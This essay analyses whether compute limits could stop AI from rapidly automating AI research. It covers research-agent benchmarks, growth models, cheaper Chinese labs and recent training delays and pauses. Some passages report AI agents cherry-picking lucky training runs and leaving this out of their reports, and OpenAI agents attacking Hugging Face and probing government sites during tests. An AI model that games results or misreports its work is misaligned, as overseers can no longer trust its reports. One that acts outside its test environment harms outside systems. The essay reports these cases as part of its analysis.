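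The most important dispute is about which experiments matter. Davidson argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of those a laboratory can run. The laboratory will use the same algorithms to make its frontier model more capable, so on this view a near-frontier experiment will still need as much compute as before.

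Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of these experiments that the world could run fell considerably, yet he sees no sign that progress has slowed.

The effect could be large. At current growth rates, each year's new chips can carry out only half as many frontier-sized runs as the previous year's, so after five years the number would have fallen by a factor of 32. Researchers would have noticed if progress had slowed by anything like that much.

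But the world's total may be the wrong measure, because the leading laboratories took a growing share of the chips. Each may have been able to run about as many near-frontier experiments as before, as Whitfill and Wu assume. A moderate slowdown could also have gone undetected, because estimates of software progress differ by more than a factor of two and some of the measured gains came from running old inventions such as the transformer at larger sizes. Davidson's argument therefore works well against a bottleneck tied to the world's supply of chips, but less well against one tied to a single laboratory's compute.

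He also finds the low ceilings implausible. He expects unlimited superintelligent researchers could make software progress at least 10 times as fast as today, and probably more than 30 times. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. He bases this on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not on measurements. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

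Davidson's remaining argument is that compute limits progress only if it limits every route to better AI. This argument is weaker if the routes all depend on compute. Generating synthetic data requires running models, for example, and a laboratory may still want to test a new data mix close to full scale before relying on it.

Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defined such an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without new hardware.

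### How much compute a better choice of experiments saves

In 2026, researchers began to measure some of what Davidson had to guess. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight new research tasks, such as selecting training text or fine-tuning a model, and tested each AI model as follows:

1. The model studies the task and describes an experiment, but can't write or run any experiment code.
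2. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment on a single H100 chip and reports the result.
3. The model uses the result to plan its next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

The team also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The experts had the same coding agent and limits, but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model took 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

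The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved much more in how quickly they reach a good result than in the quality of their final results.

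This multiplier applies to compute rather than labour in the production function, so it raises the limit on research effort. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour can only double research effort. If the researchers also use compute 2.3 times as efficiently, the limit rises to 4.6 times the original level. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could keep raising its limit for as long as its AI researchers kept getting better at choosing experiments.

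TasteVal also tested whether more thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn required Claude Opus 5.0 to keep reasoning while it waited for results, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The total cost of a run rose by 53%.

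In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. A researcher who can predict a result reliably doesn't need to run the experiment. The simplest forecast is to repeat the previous score, and random variation between runs limits how accurate any forecast can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of the simplest forecast and that limit. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030, with a range from October 2029 to December 2031.

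These tasks are easier to study than most frontier research. Scoring a result usually took less than 10 minutes, and the score was a reliable measure of progress, whereas frontier researchers often have to invent their own measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see their scores.

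The experiments were also tiny, so TasteVal can't show whether a model would foresee problems that appear only at large scale. A multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on one chip, which is not the same as needing half as many chips in a large cluster.

Choosing which problem to work on is a separate skill. Anthropic built a test of it called TASTE, which contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The company estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's label for which proposal is better only 77% of the time, so the skill is hard to score.

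### Inventing a new method

In a harder test, Epoch AI asked two AI agents to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

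GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement but made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying existing methods.

Both agents also wasted compute. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and used the results that happened to be best. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final report. Sol's report left them out. A laboratory that relied on such agents would need people to check every result, so human labour would again become a limit.

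These results are compatible with TasteVal's because the agents did different work. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the research literature, and the submissions with high compute multipliers mostly combined known techniques. The human experts didn't invent anything new either. A researcher could succeed on these tasks by choosing and combining known methods well, whereas Epoch AI had asked for a new method.

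The two tests also used different standards of comparison. Opus 5.5 was compared with what an expert could do in 40 hours of chip time, while the agents in Epoch AI's test were compared with a published success. Many human attempts to invent a training method fail too, so Epoch AI would have to give human researchers the same 3,000 GPU-hours to find out whether they would have done better. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the two models in Epoch AI's test.

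TasteVal's separate coding agent probably explains little of the difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, close to the 0.84 it achieved with the roles separated. But writing the code may matter more for a complicated new method. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still failed to match its results. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several experiments with poor results.

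Both studies found that models handle random variation in results poorly. In TasteVal, the best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. This wastes compute, and more chips wouldn't fix the problem, because a researcher who mistakes a lucky result for progress will base the next experiments on it.

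Compute does not seem to have limited the agents in Epoch AI's test. They had 75 times as much chip time as in TasteVal and still ran out of useful ideas. But this was a single task, and the same 3,000 hours of chip time might have limited more capable researchers.

### What the latest models of automated research assume

If AI systems could do all AI research, the next question would be whether each improvement in software speeds up the search for the next one by enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues give a simple model from September 2026:

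dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E stands for research labour, not for experiments as in Whitfill and Wu's formula. A is the quality of AI software, β measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. The model assumes that AI does all the research and that the AI workforce grows in proportion to A, so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

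Averaging earlier estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

This calculation leaves out limits on compute and data. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour were 0.5, with equal weights, unlimited labour could only double research effort. Progress could then speed up by a factor of at most 2^1.40, or about 2.6, before diminishing returns slowed it again, so the tenfold acceleration would never happen.

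The estimate of λ is also suspiciously high. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, even though some of them would probably duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues point out that compute and research labour grew together in the past, so some of the apparent benefit of labour may have come from compute. They consider the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible but uncertain.

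*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper, does not assume that AI will take over all research, but it does require AI to make two kinds of progress at once. AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow down the rest. It must also get more work out of each chip, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

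The paper calculates a return for each kind of progress, and an explosion requires both returns to be above 1. Its central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure is the ratio, on a logarithmic scale, of two yearly growth rates. The amount of AI work that the same computing power can do grows about 2.5-fold, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold.

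Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. According to the paper, this figure should not be read as a probability. "Compute" in this model means only the chips that run AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments or training would make an explosion less likely than in the simulations.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into two existing models. One of these, the AI Futures Model, forecasts when AI research will be automated. Using TasteVal's trend raised the share of its simulations in which better choices of research and experiments are enough to cause an explosion in AI progress from 51% to 88%. The calculation assumes that, for a given gain in general capability, the ability to choose experiments improves as much in frontier research as it does on single-chip tasks. It also assumes that the ability to choose research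 problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves equally fast.

The other calculation used the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If AI ran the whole laboratory, TasteVal's trend would be enough to make progress self-sustaining under most of that paper's assumptions. But with a third of research spending still going to people, progress would not be self-sustaining if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

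There is still little evidence from inside AI laboratories. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, which might have hidden a shortage that would appear with a fixed number of chips. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. With several years of such figures, economists could replace the constant ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

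## What happened when compute was short, cut or delayed

The cleanest test of whether compute limits progress would be to halve a frontier laboratory's chips, change nothing else and wait a few years, but nobody has done this. In the closest cases, something else changed along with the compute, so each case is evidence on a narrower question.

### GPT-5: a smaller final run, but more research

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored about 12 points higher on the ECI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in where extra compute helped most. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then found that tripling the compute for reasoning post-training helped at least as much as tripling it for pretraining. If pretraining costs $200 million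 and post-training costs $2 million, tripling the compute adds $4 million for post-training and $400 million for pretraining.

Epoch AI credits reasoning with a tenfold saving in pretraining, though this factor is rough and varies between benchmarks. With that saving, $22 million of training in this example would achieve what had taken $202 million.

OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments. Reasoning training takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial takes longer on a larger model because it writes out its attempts more slowly. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI couldn't wait long.

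Chips were scarce too. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would have tied up around half of them for three months, which he thinks "would be pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had customers to serve and experiments to run. Even GPT-4.5 had been too large for a single cluster, and OpenAI had to spread its training over several, according to one of the company's system architects quoted in the article.

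Pretraining still worked for GPT-4.5, but the model disappointed many people because OpenAI had found a way to get a larger gain with less compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute from eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and presumably trained with similar methods. GPT-4.5 had ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and it did about as well as this trend predicted, or slightly better.

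GPT-5 is a poor test of what happens when a laboratory has less compute, because OpenAI's compute grew. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, OpenAI had about 2.5 times as much R&D compute in 2025. The final training run shrank, but the research behind it probably grew. So GPT-5 shows that a frontier model can improve at least once without a larger final run when the laboratory has plenty of compute for experiments.

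The saving was also temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that laboratories could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, and tripling it would then take as much compute as tripling pretraining. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. A year later, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far. OpenAI had used up the post-training gains that took the least compute, or at least no longer thought they were enough.

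### Chinese laboratories with a tenth of the compute

Chinese labs have had less compute than their American rivals for years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

Yet the best Chinese models are only a few months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag for models whose parameters anyone can download, which include most of the leading Chinese ones. Raschka counted back from the day each model's parameters became public to the day a proprietary model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale built for comparing models over time.

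| Model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

These figures show the lags at their shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had come out in between. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is consistent with a lag longer than three months.

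Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model 5 ECI points behind the frontier on 1 September, or about four months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Mozilla's fit to METR's time horizons gives a lag of 4.4 months. At the rate closed models improve, that lag means they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing models from different years on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is specific to its era. It says that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

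An open model may be behind for reasons other than having less compute. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies, but its model was further behind than Moonshot's.

A rough calculation shows how far behind a laboratory with a tenth of the compute ought to be. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, a laboratory with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would be about 10 months behind. A lag of three to four months corresponds to a gap of only 2 to 2.5 times, so Chinese laboratories seem to make up a factor of 4 or 5 in some other way. (This treats the gap in spending as a gap in training compute, and the pace of software progress is itself very uncertain.)

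Some of that factor comes from their own research. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much. R1 scores only 3 points lower than o1 on the ECI. Moonshot needed about half the compute with Muon, and a test model with Attention Residuals needed 20% less. Together, the two methods would make training 2.4 times as efficient if their savings multiplied in full. But Moonshot published both, so a laboratory with ten times the compute can use them too. Epoch AI expects inventions like the transformer, which save more in larger runs, to help the richer laboratories most.

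Copying helps laboratories that are behind more than those in front, though it still takes time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories had reasoning models within months of o1's release, some of them trained with several times less compute. But even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might need three months for a new training run. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with an Anthropic model only 64 days after that model's release, so Moonshot had probably done much of the work before then.

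Distillation may account for the largest part, since a distilled model's compute total leaves out the compute used for its teacher model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens this way, about 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold saving is consistent with the factor of 4 or 5 above, though both numbers are rough. Distillation can't replace a laboratory's own reinforcement learning.

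Copying and distillation would not help a laboratory take the lead, because both depend on someone else being ahead. A laboratory with less compute could overtake its rivals only by finding better methods faster than they do, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect that. OpenAI and Google, which both have a great deal of compute, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern transformer-based language models.

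The Chinese case is therefore good evidence that a laboratory can follow closely with much less compute, but weak evidence that the frontier would have moved as fast without the larger budgets. If American companies kept their best models to themselves, the lag might grow even with the same compute gap. Epoch AI doubts that the capability gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips and Chinese chipmakers can't expand production quickly.

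### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic chose to postpone the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to a passage from Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters better and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision, and calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely.

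The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2–3 days later, though he thinks this is slightly too low. His comparison assumes that Anthropic delays one pretraining run but continues its other research.

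A simplified calculation shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from the AI Futures Project:

1. Researchers keep improving their methods while they wait. If software improves threefold a year, a run that starts six weeks later is about 13% more efficient.
2. New chips keep arriving. If Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year, the later run can use 17% more of them.
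3. Together, these make the run 33% faster. A run that would have taken four months takes three, so the new model arrives 12 days late instead of 42.
4. Until it arrives, researchers work with the previous model. If the new one would have made research 20% faster, 12 days without it cost about two days of progress.

In the meantime, Anthropic can use the chips set aside for the run to do experiments or post-train an existing model. The calculation leaves this out.

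The result is close to Lifland's, but other reasonable numbers give longer delays:

| The new model arrives | It would speed up research by 20% | It would double the speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days late | 2 days lost | 6 days lost |
| 42 days late | 7 days lost | 21 days lost |

Better methods can make up for lost time only if they accumulate during the delay and are used in the later training run. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), which proposes a way to slow development, gives this catch-up as a reason not to delay training itself. It would instead stop a company from using each new model in its own research until a fixed period of safety testing ends.

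In the AI Futures Project's model, such waiting periods also seem to matter more. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that applying it to every new model from then on would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that the 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delays add up because every new generation of models starts helping with research later. Each delay stays fairly short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

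The estimate of 2–3 days assumes, most importantly, that research can advance without the large run. If the next important ability appears only in a full-sized model, and no small experiment can reveal or replace it, progress could be delayed by the full six weeks. The estimate also assumes that staff keep working on capabilities. According to a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers to alignment and safety, which could slow progress more than the late run does.

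Another commenter asks whether Anthropic would have started in November at all. It may have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training them anyway, so the true delay could be close to zero. A delay at Anthropic also would not change when a dangerous capability arrived if another company was going to reach it first.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks is a large part of a few months' lead but a small part of the time needed to develop several generations of models. No result supports either view yet, because the run is not due to start until January.

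The same reasoning applies to proposals that limit only pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor them better. He acknowledges that this limit would not cover advances outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but consider other ways of slowing development more effective.

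### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its AI agents had acted outside their tests. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese news site Yicai, 刘 (2026) links the decision to an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test in July. By 19 August OpenAI had resumed part of the work, but its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI used smaller runs to study how the models behaved. Altman said he still expected new models soon, but that the pause would affect later releases.

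On 25 September OpenAI paused training again, this time without giving a date for resuming. The pause covered training, evaluation and tool use by its most powerful models, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), an article on a small French site. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* confirms that this was the second pause in three months. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described the isolated systems the company had built for training and testing, and included a section on resuming frontier training.

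Le Recul points out that OpenAI released a new model four days after the second pause began. The release is weak evidence about the effect of the pause, because companies have usually finished training a model by the time they release it. Any delay would show up in the models that were still in training, and outsiders would need to know OpenAI's original schedule to measure it. Altman's remark is the best evidence of a delay, but he didn't say how long it was. Some readers 刘 quotes suspect that laboratories could use safety pauses to explain away disappointing training runs, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

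The new safety measures may set OpenAI's work back more than the August pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model activity it watches. With a fixed number of chips, the monitored work runs at about 83% of its earlier speed. After 12 weeks, this adds up to two weeks of lost work, and the loss grows for as long as the monitoring continues.

### One late run and years of less compute

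A lab that delays a training run keeps its chips, and its researchers can keep testing ideas. If it had less compute for years, it would have to shrink its final runs, do fewer experiments, or both.

At the same 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, a laboratory that permanently had half as many chips, but equally good methods, would be about three months behind where it would otherwise have been. But running fewer experiments would probably also slow its search for better methods. If its software improved 2.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold, it would be five and a half months behind after three years, and the gap would keep growing. By contrast, a single six-week delay sets a laboratory back by at most about six weeks, and usually less, because better methods and new chips make up for some of the lost time.

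None of the four cases measures how much a shortage slows software progress, which is the uncertain part of this calculation. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training for weeks and kept their research compute. The Chinese laboratories come closer to a lasting shortage, but they had stronger models to learn from. If every laboratory had a tenth of its compute, nobody could catch up by copying a rival with more compute, and the lag would probably be closer to the 10 months calculated above than to the Chinese laboratories' three or four. The lag could then grow as laboratories ran fewer experiments on new methods. GPT-5 might also have come later, because OpenAI needed a lot of compute for experiments to find out how to make its final run smaller.
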